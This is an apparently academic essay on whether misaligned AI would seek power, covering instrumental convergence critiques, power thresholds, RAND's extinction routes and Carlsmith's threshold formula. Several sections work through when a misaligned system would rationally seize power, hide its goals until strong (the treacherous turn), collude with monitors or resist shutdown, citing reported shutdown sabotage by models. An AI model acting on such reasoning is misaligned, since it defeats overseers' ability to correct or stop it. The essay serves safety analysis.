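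The step from the second claim to the third also fails for Thorstad himself. He does pursue money, and he hopes to be paid every month. But few people would pursue it if doing so would greatly harm others, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He adds that most people find that prospect unappealing, so they aren't held back only because they expect to fail.

The bank example does show that neither inference is valid as it stands, but a misaligned system might lack the values that stop the robbery. Someone who cared only about money and was certain to escape would have good reason to rob the bank. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly conclude that an agent will refrain from taking a region's resources only if its values concerning that region weigh strongly against doing so. The dispute therefore returns to how badly training could distort a system's values.

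Thorstad also makes three objections to the theorem about shutdown. His first is that it supports the wrong claim. An agent that avoids being switched off isn't necessarily trying to disempower anyone, and "power" in the theorem only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, such as saving the whales.

His second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within it but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers have found a remarkably easy safety measure, or a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same and would not care how many there are. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but it undermines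 the original argument, which also relied on counting states.

The third objection is that counting the permutations of an agent's values doesn't show how likely the agent is to have them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations in which he commits a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

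This last objection seems right, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it. They say that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only if we have no other information, and that in practice we have some, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find. The theorem is thus a reasonable guide to a system whose goals are completely unknown, but it can't show that training produces such systems.

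### What a system with random goals would do

Gallow makes another criticism of the argument in *Instrumental Divergence*. He argues that even if a superintelligent agent's desires were a random sample of all possible desires, catastrophe would not be the default outcome.

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. Similarly, an agent whose only aim is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has reason not to stop to acquire resources or improve its own intelligence, because the milk would arrive later.

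Gallow then proves that in a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either act. This holds even if one of the acts is taking over the world, because no outcome is more desirable on average than any other. But he finds three biases in more complicated decisions. An agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many simple cases it is also more likely to keep its current desires than to change them, so Gallow considers keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. The agent also favours choices that allow it more choices later.

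The last of these follows the same logic as the two doors. Suppose someone offers the agent a different prize each day, and the game ends as soon as it accepts one. The agent compares the first prize with the best of all the later ones, so it will probably wait.

Gallow denies that having more choices amounts to having more power, or even to being safer. In one of his examples, an agent can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette. If it survives a round, it faces the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices, so an agent with random desires is biased towards playing, even though each round has a one-in-six chance of killing it. People also tend to force decisions on an agent, so a future without humans might contain fewer choices than one with them.

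He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People picking a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either. Similarly, an AI with random desires might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to garden, but still very unlikely to exterminate humanity.

There are two reasonable replies to this. First, many different plans could begin with seizing power, just as many plans in the prize game begin with waiting, so their combined probability, which is what matters, could be high even if each plan is improbable. Second, the risk need not be high to be alarming. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, remarks that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But neither reply shows that the combined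 probability is close to 50 percent, and Gallow seems right that this depends on which decisions a real system would face.

### When power is most tempting

In response to Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad, Tarsney tries to state precisely what is true in the idea of instrumental convergence. He represents an agent's future as a decision tree that branches at each choice or chance event and ends in a set of final outcomes. From any point in the tree, each strategy gives the agent some probability of reaching each outcome. Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery, and he treats a point as more powerful if it makes a wider range of lotteries available.

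He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks the lottery with the best average result by its own standards. Its goals are random, in the sense that no outcome is favoured in advance and no pattern of preferences is ruled out, except that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. "A wider range" can mean several things, and the strength of the prediction varies accordingly:

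| What the more powerful position offers | How an agent with random goals chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, plus others | It is more likely to choose the more powerful position. |
| The same, with room to improve on every lottery in every direction | It is practically certain to choose the more powerful position. |
| As in the first row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position. |
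| As in the second row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | It is more likely to choose the more powerful position. |

The first row provides a better argument for survival than counting states does. An agent that stays alive can always do nothing, which would leave the world roughly as it would have been without the agent, and it can also do many other things. Dreamland doesn't undermine this argument, because an agent that stays outside and can enter later has all the options of an agent inside, plus others, however many sheep-counting states there are. The second row fits all-purpose resources such as money and energy, to the extent that they help with any goal. Real choices rarely fit either row exactly, because most of them open some possibilities and close others.

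Tarsney proves that such trade-offs limit what anyone can predict. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome should choose the first position, where it can avoid that outcome with certainty. An agent that cares only about achieving one outcome should choose the second, where its chance of success is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither position is more powerful for agents in general. Unless we know more about how an agent's goals came about, no complete ranking of positions by power can correctly predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose.

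The problem largely disappears at the extreme of absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever it wants. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He therefore expects most agents with a good chance of getting it to be tempted to try, unless they can already expect very good results without it or would have to give up a great deal to seek it. In a world where many actors hold each other in check, even the strongest could not hope for nearly absolute power, and instrumental convergence might be little help in predicting what they would do.

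This only partly answers the bank example. An agent that valued other people's welfare would count their disempowerment as a drawback of absolute power, and it might refuse that power for the same reason that Thorstad refuses to rob a bank. As in rapid swamping, though, a large enough gain could outweigh its concern for others. Tarsney does not claim that real systems will have random goals, and he allows that their values may make them unwilling to seek power.

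One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and refuse to give way, as a misaligned system and the people who would try to stop it do.

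Even if these criticisms are right, some systems would have a strong tendency to seek power, while others would have none. The tendency depends partly on the system's goals. A system that only has to fetch milk gains nothing from seizing a power station, and one that cares enough about people's control over their own future will not take it from them. The tendency also depends on how much power the system could gain. A misaligned system with no prospect of overcoming people's resistance has little reason to try, but it could have a strong reason once it became more capable, even if its goals stayed the same. Its good behaviour while it is weak is therefore limited evidence of how it would behave later.

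## How much power is enough

No fixed level of capability makes a misaligned system dangerous, because a system's power depends partly on the resistance it meets. Suppose a program can break into any computer whose owner is more than a month behind on security updates. It could switch off the whole grid in a country where most power companies are two years behind, but it couldn't disrupt the electricity supply in a country where they all update weekly, even though it would get the same score on a test of hacking skill in both places.

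Similarly, Critch and Krueger (2020) point out in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that a virus can destroy a large organism without being more intelligent than it in any ordinary sense. The virus only has to get past the immune system, which is a narrow problem.

The resistance an AI system would face also changes over time. Carlsmith notes that the first superintelligent system will arrive in a world different from today's. By then, somewhat weaker AI systems will probably have done a great deal of work on cybersecurity and on tools for monitoring their successors. A system that could overwhelm today's defences might therefore fail against the defences in place when it arrives. The world could also become easier to attack if people let their defences lapse or connected more machinery to networks.

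### Three proposed thresholds

Bostrom's threshold is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other assets large enough for complete world domination. A system could cause a catastrophe with far less power. For example, it might launch an attack that destroyed itself and most of civilisation, possibly killing billions of people.

For this reason, Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes a lower threshold called a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. His blog post *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) gives the example of a system that acts too early and kills hundreds of millions of people. He adds that a system that turns on its creators may only be seeking more freedom to act and the means to fend off stronger AI systems, rather than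 trying to take over the world.

Critch and Krueger use a third threshold. They call an AI technology prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth in a way that passes two tests. The transformation must be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. And no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if they all agreed to try. They describe three kinds of capability that might make a system prepotent:

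- **Technological autonomy:** The system outperforms the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals. It might then build other prepotent systems, or expand its own activities as people have expanded theirs at the expense of other animals.
- **Replication speed:** The system copies itself and uses up physical resources too quickly for people to intervene.
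- **Social acumen:** The system manipulates nations into giving up control of their resources, either suddenly or gradually.

One of these might be enough, so a prepotent system need not be superintelligent or even match people in general reasoning.

| Threshold | What it takes | A case that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage (Bostrom) | The system could achieve complete world domination. | A system that could kill hundreds of millions of people but could not rule the survivors |
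| Major strategic advantage (Sotala) | The system could pose a catastrophic risk to human society. | A system that could bankrupt one large company |
| Prepotence (Critch and Krueger) | Deploying the system would transform the Earth, and people could not stop or reverse this. | A system that people could stop if they all agreed to |

If the catastrophe is mass death, premise 3 requires only a major strategic advantage. A permanent loss of human control requires more, because the system would have to prevent people from ever regaining it.

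A system can be dangerous without being prepotent, because people seldom act in unison. If stopping a system would take the cooperation of every government, the system isn't prepotent, but it might still succeed because some governments refuse. Prepotence depends on what a system does as well as what it could do. A system that could conquer the world but never tries has a decisive strategic advantage, but it isn't prepotent if its deployment changes very little.

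### The Human Fragility Argument

Critch and Krueger argue that people would probably not survive a prepotent system unless its makers had worked to make it safe. They call this the Human Fragility Argument, and it doesn't require the system to be hostile or even to have goals.

People can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions. They need oxygen, liquid water, food they can digest, tolerable levels of temperature, air pressure and radiation, and an environment free of many poisonous compounds. Losing any one of these would be enough to kill them. Machines can already operate outside this range, under the ocean, in space and on Mars. A prepotent system would by definition change the Earth on a global scale in ways nobody could undo. People might survive the first changes, but as more changes accumulated, one would probably push some condition beyond what people can tolerate.

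Suppose, for illustration, that there are seven such conditions and that each has a 70 percent chance of staying within human limits. If these chances are independent, the chance that all seven do is 0.7⁷, or about 8 percent. Extinction could therefore be likely even though each route to it is unlikely.

Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily chosen prepotent system to an arbitrarily chosen planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions also applies to this comparison, because nobody would choose a system arbitrarily. A real system would start on Earth, where people already live, and its makers would presumably want to keep living there.

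Critch and Krueger largely accept this. They say that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety, but they leave open how much would be enough. They cite Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which implies that catastrophic failures are to be expected in complex, tightly coupled systems. They also cite studies of highly reliable organisations, which suggest that people can run hazardous operations for decades without incident. Even decades of safe operation would be only partly reassuring, since a prepotent system would have to remain safe indefinitely.

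### RAND's study of extinction

RAND, an American research organisation, examined specific routes to extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, describes its method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

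They studied three routes:

- **Nuclear war:** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by this route. Even if a system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are so numerous and so widely dispersed that some would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Pathogens:** They could not rule this route out. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The system would therefore also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
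- **Climate change:** Ordinary global warming would not be enough, because people would move, if necessary to the poles. But the mass production of much more potent greenhouse gases could leave nowhere to go. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of the hypothesis, but says it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in bringing it about.

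The researchers concluded that a system would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running with nobody left to maintain it. The first is a misaligned goal, and the other three are forms of power. Vermeer writes that a system missing any of the four would fail, but he thinks someone could plausibly build one that had them all, perhaps unintentionally.

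The report concludes that extinction by these routes is not plausible unless someone or something deliberately pursues it, and that even a deliberate attempt would face significant constraints. That conclusion is much less reassuring about lesser catastrophes. Vermeer says that a nuclear war started by AI would be cataclysmic even if some people survived. The report also warns, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, that a much smaller population in a collapsed society would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, and that an attacker might combine several methods.

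The requirement of a deliberate objective can be reconciled with the Human Fragility Argument, in which extinction is a side effect, because the two assume different amounts of human resistance. The RAND researchers thought nobody could heat the planet that much unintentionally, since it would require hiding the work from human observers. A prepotent system would not need to hide the work, because people could not stop it from heating the planet openly as a by-product of its industry.

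*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that the study uses the wrong threshold. People who seize power rarely kill everyone they want to rule. When the German air force bombed Rotterdam in 1940, it killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. The reply argues that once a system had taken control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

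The general point is sound, and it matters here because a permanent loss of human control counts as a catastrophe even if everyone survives. But the Rotterdam figure is misleading. The Dutch surrendered because they believed, with good reason given the German army's strength, that further resistance was pointless. The example shows that a conqueror may need to kill relatively few people, not that it needs little power.

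The reply also objects that the study gives no reason why an advanced system would limit itself to three routes. The objection is fair, since three researchers' failure to think of a fourth route is weak evidence about what a far more capable system could devise. But a claim about routes no one has thought of is hard to test, and the reply concedes that its own scenarios are speculative.

### Global vulnerability conditions

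Saying that a system "could" take over the world might mean that it is almost certain to succeed, or that it has one chance in twenty. Carlsmith's account includes both cases, because he says a system has a dangerous rogue option if some form of rogue action open to it has a non-trivial chance of success.

He then asks what would happen if people made no active effort to limit what their AI systems can do. If one or more systems would then have a dangerous option for permanently disempowering humanity, the world is in a global vulnerability condition. Human control then depends on some combination of people restricting the systems' options and the systems not choosing to seek power. Nuclear weapons have put the world in a similar position since the Cold War, because the safety of cities depends partly on the safeguards around the weapons and partly on leaders deciding not to use them.

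Global vulnerability varies in three ways. People might still be trying to block every dangerous option, or they might have accepted that some remain open and be relying on the systems' motivations. A takeover might require one system or many, and its success might be very likely or only possible. A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case, in which a single system would very probably succeed.

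Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent system would have such an advantage if AI capabilities rose extremely fast. But he thinks people may well be able to avoid this. Unless one project is far ahead, rival projects' systems will also be growing more powerful. It is also unclear how much of an advantage superintelligence would give over large numbers of fast, easily copied systems that are only somewhat better than humans.

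This hope relies on powerful AI systems to keep one another in check, and those systems might go rogue too. Carlsmith therefore thinks the weaker forms of global vulnerability will be much harder to avoid, and that the default path to superintelligent agents leads to one of them. He treats how hard it would be to prevent disempowerment under those conditions as a separate question. But his account shows why people would not be safe just because no single system was all-powerful.

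### Many systems acting together

Carlsmith suggests treating each copy of a trained model as a separate AI system, so a company that runs a million copies of one model has a million systems. A capable system is unlikely to remain the only one of its kind. Critch and Krueger argue that its creators will have an incentive to sell copies and that other research groups will have reasons to reproduce its abilities. Copies could also multiply quickly if there is a hardware overhang, one of the routes to power in Sotala's chapter. In an overhang, far more computing power is available than the first advanced system needs, so it could run many copies of itself at once.

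Extra AI systems make it easier to resist a rogue one if they remain loyal to people, but harder if they don't. Suppose ten equally powerful systems exist, one goes rogue, and the other nine help to contain it. If five of the nine then change sides, there are six rogue systems and only four left to contain them. Each defection shifts the balance by two, because it adds a system to one side and removes one from the other.

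Carlsmith distinguishes two ways several systems could seek power. In the coordinated case, they work together. For example, a system monitoring another might recognise that the other is misbehaving and approve its actions anyway. The monitor might have had no dangerous options by itself. In the uncoordinated case, the systems go rogue independently. For example, people might ask one company's system to help stop a rival company's rogue system, and the first system might then go rogue too.

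Both cases require more to go wrong than a takeover by a single system, because all the systems involved have to be misaligned. In the coordinated case, the systems must also be able to cooperate and have a reason to, even though sharing power with systems that have different goals would leave less for each. Carlsmith adds that someone who predicts such cooperation should explain why the systems would not make a deal with people instead. Systems that act independently must all go rogue within a limited period, because otherwise people could stop one before the next began.

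These requirements make a collective takeover less likely, but how much less depends on how closely the systems' faults are correlated. Suppose a takeover needs three misaligned systems, and each has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, the probability that all three are misaligned is 0.1 percent. If the three are identical copies that share every fault, it is 10 percent. Carlsmith expects the faults of copies of the same model to be highly correlated. Different companies' models might also have somewhat correlated faults if the companies use similar training methods. But even copies with the same training might not share a goal, since each might want power only for itself.

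Critch and Krueger also describe how separate developers could create a dangerous system that neither intended. Group A deploys a powerful system that lacks one key ability. Group B then publishes an algorithm that provides that ability, and Group A's system finds the algorithm and becomes prepotent. Each group might have tested its own work thoroughly and found nothing that people couldn't stop.

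### Intelligence and power

One objection is that intelligence is not the same as power. A system might design a new machine in seconds, but someone still has to build the factory, obtain the materials and test the result. Experiments take as long as the cells, metals or crops involved take to change. Parliaments, courts and armies follow procedures that intelligence alone cannot speed up.

Suppose a project takes two years of thinking and eight years of construction, experiments and waiting for permission. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than people would cut the thinking to less than a day, but the project would still take just over eight years. For much of that time, people could notice what was happening and stop it.

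One reply is that a system without hands can act through people it pays or persuades. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that it might steal money and hire people, or spread stories that weaken the will to resist. Critch and Krueger point out that the Holocaust resulted in large part from Adolf Hitler's highly influential words at a time of political unrest. He needed no superhuman abilities to get others to act for him, although he also had a party and eventually a state behind him.

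A system could also take over existing machinery, which would avoid the years needed to build it. RAND has considered a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI system.

These replies remove some delays but not others. Hired workers can assemble equipment, but they can't make a slow experiment run faster, and anyone who helps might become suspicious. Besides slowing a rogue system down, institutions such as police forces, auditors and security teams would look for it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before it could cause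 doomsday. Of these, only long-term planning is mainly a matter of intelligence. Success at the others would depend heavily on how well people guard their systems.

Slowness protects people only if they use the time to respond. An eight-year project to seize power would fail if people discovered it in the second year and shut it down. It could still succeed if it looked like ordinary business throughout, or if people welcomed each step. RAND researchers have since studied a gradual process of this kind. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux discusses a model of how AI could erode human agency over time.

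AI's dependence on human labour is a stronger constraint, but mainly on extinction. The RAND study found that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI currently relies on would almost certainly shut down. A system that needed engineers to run its power stations would therefore have a strong reason to keep those engineers alive, but it could still take control of them.

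## When a misaligned system would choose to act

A system's power affects both whether an attempt to take control would succeed and whether the attempt is worth making, given the system's goals. A burglar who wants a painting may leave it in the museum while the alarm works and steal it when the alarm fails, even though he wanted it just as much before.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the tendencies towards self-protection and resource acquisition that Omohundro described are most threatening in a system that is sure to win a conflict with people. A system that might win but can't be confident of it has less motive to choose conflict over cooperation. On this view, the likelihood of aggression depends on how much the system expects to get from cooperating, compared with what it would get from successful aggression and from failure.

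Lowering misaligned systems' chance of success can greatly reduce the number of catastrophes, because fewer systems try and a smaller share of those succeed. Suppose there are 100 misaligned systems, each in a separate world, and each will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above some minimum. The minimums are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. If every system has an 80 percent chance of success, about 80 will try and 64 will succeed. If the chance is 40 percent, about 40 will try and 16 will succeed, so halving the chance of success cuts the number of catastrophes to a quarter.

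### Four factors in the choice

Carlsmith argues that writing on AI risk, including his own 2021 report, has often neglected this part of the problem. Besides prerequisites about a system's agency and motivations, his 2025 essay sets out what he calls incentive prerequisites, the conditions under which going rogue would be rational overall for the system. Its best rogue option has to beat its best permitted option, given everything it cares about.

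His example is an employee who is considering hacking into her company's payment system. She has roughly an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to leave the country and live under a false identity.

| Factor | In the employee's case | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the best permitted option | How much she likes her job and salary | S |
| Ambition for the pay-out | How much she wants $10 million and a life on the run | W |
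| Inhibition about the path | How much she dislikes lying and stealing | c |
| Aversion to failure | How much she dreads the outcomes in which the theft fails, such as prison | F (lower if failure is worse) |

A misaligned system deciding whether to seize power would have to consider what it would actually get by the means available to it. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of the essay, Carlsmith points out that someone might be glad to be given a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but if they could take it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons, they would get a wasteland. Similarly, an AI system would gain less from seizing the world's power stations and chip factories if it had to wreck them in the process, or if it had to share the gains with other AI systems that want different things.

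### The threshold for acting

A little algebra turns these factors into a threshold. Let p be the system's estimate of its chance of success, and suppose it pays the cost c whether or not it succeeds. Acting is better than permitted conduct when

pW + (1 − p)F − c > S

which, as long as success is better than failure, is the same as

p > (S + c − F)/(W − F).

Suppose ruling the world is worth 1 to a system and a failed attempt is worth 0. If permitted conduct is worth half as much as success (S = 0.5), and the system has a moderate dislike of what it would have to do (c = 0.2), it should act only if its chance of success is above 70 percent.

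Now consider a system that values resources linearly, so twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it. If permitted conduct gives it a thousandth of what it could seize, then S = 0.001. If it also has no inhibitions, then c = 0 and the threshold is 0.1 percent, so it would gamble on a one-in-500 chance of success. Few people would risk a comfortable life on such odds, even for an enormous fortune, because the first million matters far more to them than the thousandth million.

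If failing were as bad for the linear system as success is good (F = −1), its threshold would jump to just over 50 percent. But a system that cares only about resources can't lose more than it has, so failure probably wouldn't be that bad for it.

Much of the disagreement about how tempting a takeover would be therefore comes from disagreement about S. One reader of Carlsmith's earlier post expected S to be very close to zero because the system's values would hardly overlap with people's. Another replied that a system with alien values could still get rich lawfully by selling its labour and buy a huge number of paperclips, whereas a violent takeover would be expensive and risky and would unite many opponents. This second reader added that even an easy takeover might not be worth it if compromise offered nearly as much.

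*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) grants some merit to objections of this kind, and accepts that we shouldn't expect a system to try to disempower humanity if the disadvantages outweigh the benefits. But the paper expresses doubt that moderate power would usually be enough, since many open-ended goals would benefit from massive amounts of power. That seems right for a system like the linear one, but is much less convincing for a system that has modest goals or values several different things. We can't tell from the formula which kind of system training will produce.

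### How the risk of shutdown changes the choice

The value of permitted conduct also depends on how long people will let it continue. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, builds a model around this point. A system earns a reward r at every step while it runs. As long as it stays under human control, there is a fixed chance d at each step that people will permanently shut it down. It can end this risk by taking control, which costs it C and the reward for that step. It discounts rewards by a factor γ per step, as in Turner and colleagues' definition of power. The two options are worth

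- r/(1 − γ(1 − d)) if the system cooperates, and
- γr/(1 − γ) − C if it takes control.

With γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth about 50r and taking control is worth 99r − C. The system should therefore take control unless C exceeds about 49 steps' reward. An impatient system with γ = 0.5 should never take control, because even if C were zero, doing so would be worth only r, compared with nearly 2r for cooperating.

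Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds, and this assumption does a lot of the work in his warning that a capable, far-sighted system will by default choose confrontation. His figures can go into the threshold formula instead, with C at zero and failure worth nothing:

| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating (γ = 0.99, r = 1) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | No chance is high enough |
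| 1 percent | 50.3 | 51 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.2 | 9 percent |

The first row reflects the model's narrow assumption that control brings only safety from shutdown. A real system might also want more resources. Shutting down a dangerous system removes the danger, but the other rows show that a standing threat of shutdown leaves the system with less to lose. This could make an attempt to take control more likely, unless overseers also reduce the system's chance of success.

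### When success is nearly certain

When p is close to 1, the value of failure has almost no effect on the choice, and the system does better by acting whenever W is greater than S + c. A system that could take over the world with almost no risk would do so even if it only slightly preferred that outcome.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk depends heavily on this special case. He cites Bostrom's example of a system that has to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure it has succeeded. Suppose the system is already 99.99 percent certain that the paperclip exists. Taking over the world could raise that probability by at most 0.01 percentage points, so the plan makes sense only if it has almost no downside. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith remarks that even a 1 percent chance of being shut down, with the paperclip destroyed,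 would make the plan less appealing. With these numbers, that risk would rule the plan out.

Inhibitions also restrain a system less when it has an overwhelming advantage, because a system with many routes to power can look for one that its inhibitions don't cover. For example, a system that refuses to kill might be willing to design another system that kills. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. It depends on having many routes rather than a high chance of success, though Carlsmith expects the two usually to go together. He is less pessimistic about the problem than many, because few routes would remain if developers could reliably instil aversions to lying, hacking, manipulating people and doing anything their overseers would object to. It isn't yet known whether developers can do this. A useful system can also be only so inhibited, since one that runs a company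 can't be averse to every form of power.

Unless a system is nearly certain to succeed, concluding that it will seize power because power would be useful requires all four factors. This fits Tarsney's finding that power is most reliably tempting when it is nearly absolute.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the system calculates expected value exactly. Carlsmith assumes only that it considers how likely its plans are to work and gives more weight to the likelier outcomes. Even this may assume too much, because a system might never consider a plan it would have liked, just as a sociopath who would feel no guilt about robbing an elderly neighbour might never think of doing it. Carlsmith worries about relying on such oversights, because people's safety would then depend on a very intelligent system continuing to make mistakes.

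The estimate p is the system's own and may be wrong. An overconfident system could launch an attempt that was bound to fail and still do great harm before people stopped it, while an underconfident one could pass up a real opportunity.

An attempt can also end in more than two ways. The employee's attempt to break into the payment system might fail unnoticed, or she might go to prison, so F has to be an average over both outcomes. A system also has smaller options than world domination, such as secretly copying itself to another computer or interfering with attempts to retrain it. Each option has its own benefit, risk and threshold. A system that would never risk a takeover attempt might still try to copy itself if it expected no penalty for getting caught.

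Some motives don't fit the formula neatly. A person may refuse a profitable deal because accepting it would be greedy, which is an objection to the whole choice rather than to the path or the pay-out alone. An absolute prohibition would need an infinite c. The formula also holds people's behaviour fixed, but they could bargain with the system or change its prospects while it decides.

The formula's most important omission is perhaps timing. It compares acting now with never acting, but a system can also wait. Saklakov argues that waiting is pointless in his model because the only thing that can change in the meantime is that the system might be shut down. In reality, a system might wait because it expects to be stronger later.

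### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the best-known account of what might happen if a misaligned system waits to act. In this scenario, which he called the treacherous turn, a system with bad goals cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough to win, it turns on them without warning.

Because of the threshold, this could happen without any change in the system's goals. Suppose an aligned system would never try to seize power, whatever its odds, and a misaligned one would try only if its chance of success were above 70 percent. Neither tries at 10, 40 or 60 percent. They behave differently only above 70 percent, where a test that exposes the misaligned system is likely to end in a takeover.

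The linear system has a reason to wait even after its chance of success passes 0.1 percent, if it expects a better chance later. If it ignored later chances, it would attempt a takeover while it was still so weak that it would almost certainly fail, and people would learn what it wanted. Suppose it expects a 50 percent chance of success next year. Waiting is then worth 0.5 to it, and it should act today only if today's chance is better than 50 percent. If there is a 20 percent risk that people will retrain it before then, and it counts retraining as worthless, waiting is worth 0.4 and its threshold falls to 40 percent. A patient system that expects to grow stronger therefore has a reason to hide its goals, but the risk of being replaced is a reason to act sooner.

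Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the resulting difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a system in situations where it could not cause a catastrophe, but they need to know what it would do in situations where it could. They can't test that directly without risking a catastrophe. The problem grows as systems improve, because more situations become dangerous. For example, a system good enough at manipulation would be unsafe to test in a long conversation with a human examiner.

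Good conduct in safe situations is still some evidence of how a system would act in dangerous ones. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also points out that a system has to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable situation.

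A further reply is that real systems don't calculate perfectly and often reveal bad goals early. How reassuring this is depends on what causes the slips. Suppose aligned systems never slip, and a tester thinks a system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned system would pass every test on purpose, the chance of misalignment is still 50 percent after a hundred clean results. But if it would slip in 5 percent of tests, independently and at random, it would get through all hundred only 0.6 percent of the time. The tester could then be more than 99 percent confident that a system with a clean record was aligned.

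Palisade Research reported in a 2025 paper, whose abstract a reader quoted on Human Progress, that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Researchers can study such behaviour far more thoroughly than psychologists can study people. Carlsmith imagines running an AI system through a huge variety of safe situations at computer speed, finding the ones that produce blackmail or deceit, and changing the training to see how the behaviour changes.

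These replies are reasons to think a perfectly concealed treacherous turn is less likely, at least for systems like today's. The problem remains, because systems may well get better at recognising tests as they get better at winning conflicts. The systems whose good behaviour mattered most would then be the best at faking it. An early warning would not be enough by itself either, since developers might train away the visible misbehaviour but leave the underlying goal intact.

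### Controlling motivations and options

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways developers can influence whether a system chooses to go rogue: motivation control and option control. Motivation control means shaping the system's goals and values, for example by strengthening its inhibitions or reducing its ambition. Option control means shaping the choices open to it, for example by improving security so that an escape is less likely to work, or by making permitted conduct more rewarding.

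In his view, research has concentrated too much on two extremes: making a system so trustworthy that developers could safely give it any amount of power, and restricting it so tightly that it couldn't do serious harm even with the worst possible motives. Societies rarely achieve either with people. Hardly anyone would be safe with unlimited power, and societies prevent crime partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong.

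The threshold formula shows why two measures can work together when neither is enough alone. Suppose the system with a threshold of 70 percent has a 90 percent chance of success.

| Measure | Chance of success | Threshold | Does acting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | Yes |
| Better security | 75% | 70% | Yes |
| Stronger inhibitions (c rises from 0.2 to 0.3) | 90% | 80% | Yes |
| Both | 75% | 80% | No |

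Developers would not know these numbers for a real system, so they would want a much wider margin. They could also raise the threshold by making failure worse for the system, but Carlsmith urges great care on ethical and practical grounds, and he is extremely wary of using punishment as a safety tool for AI.

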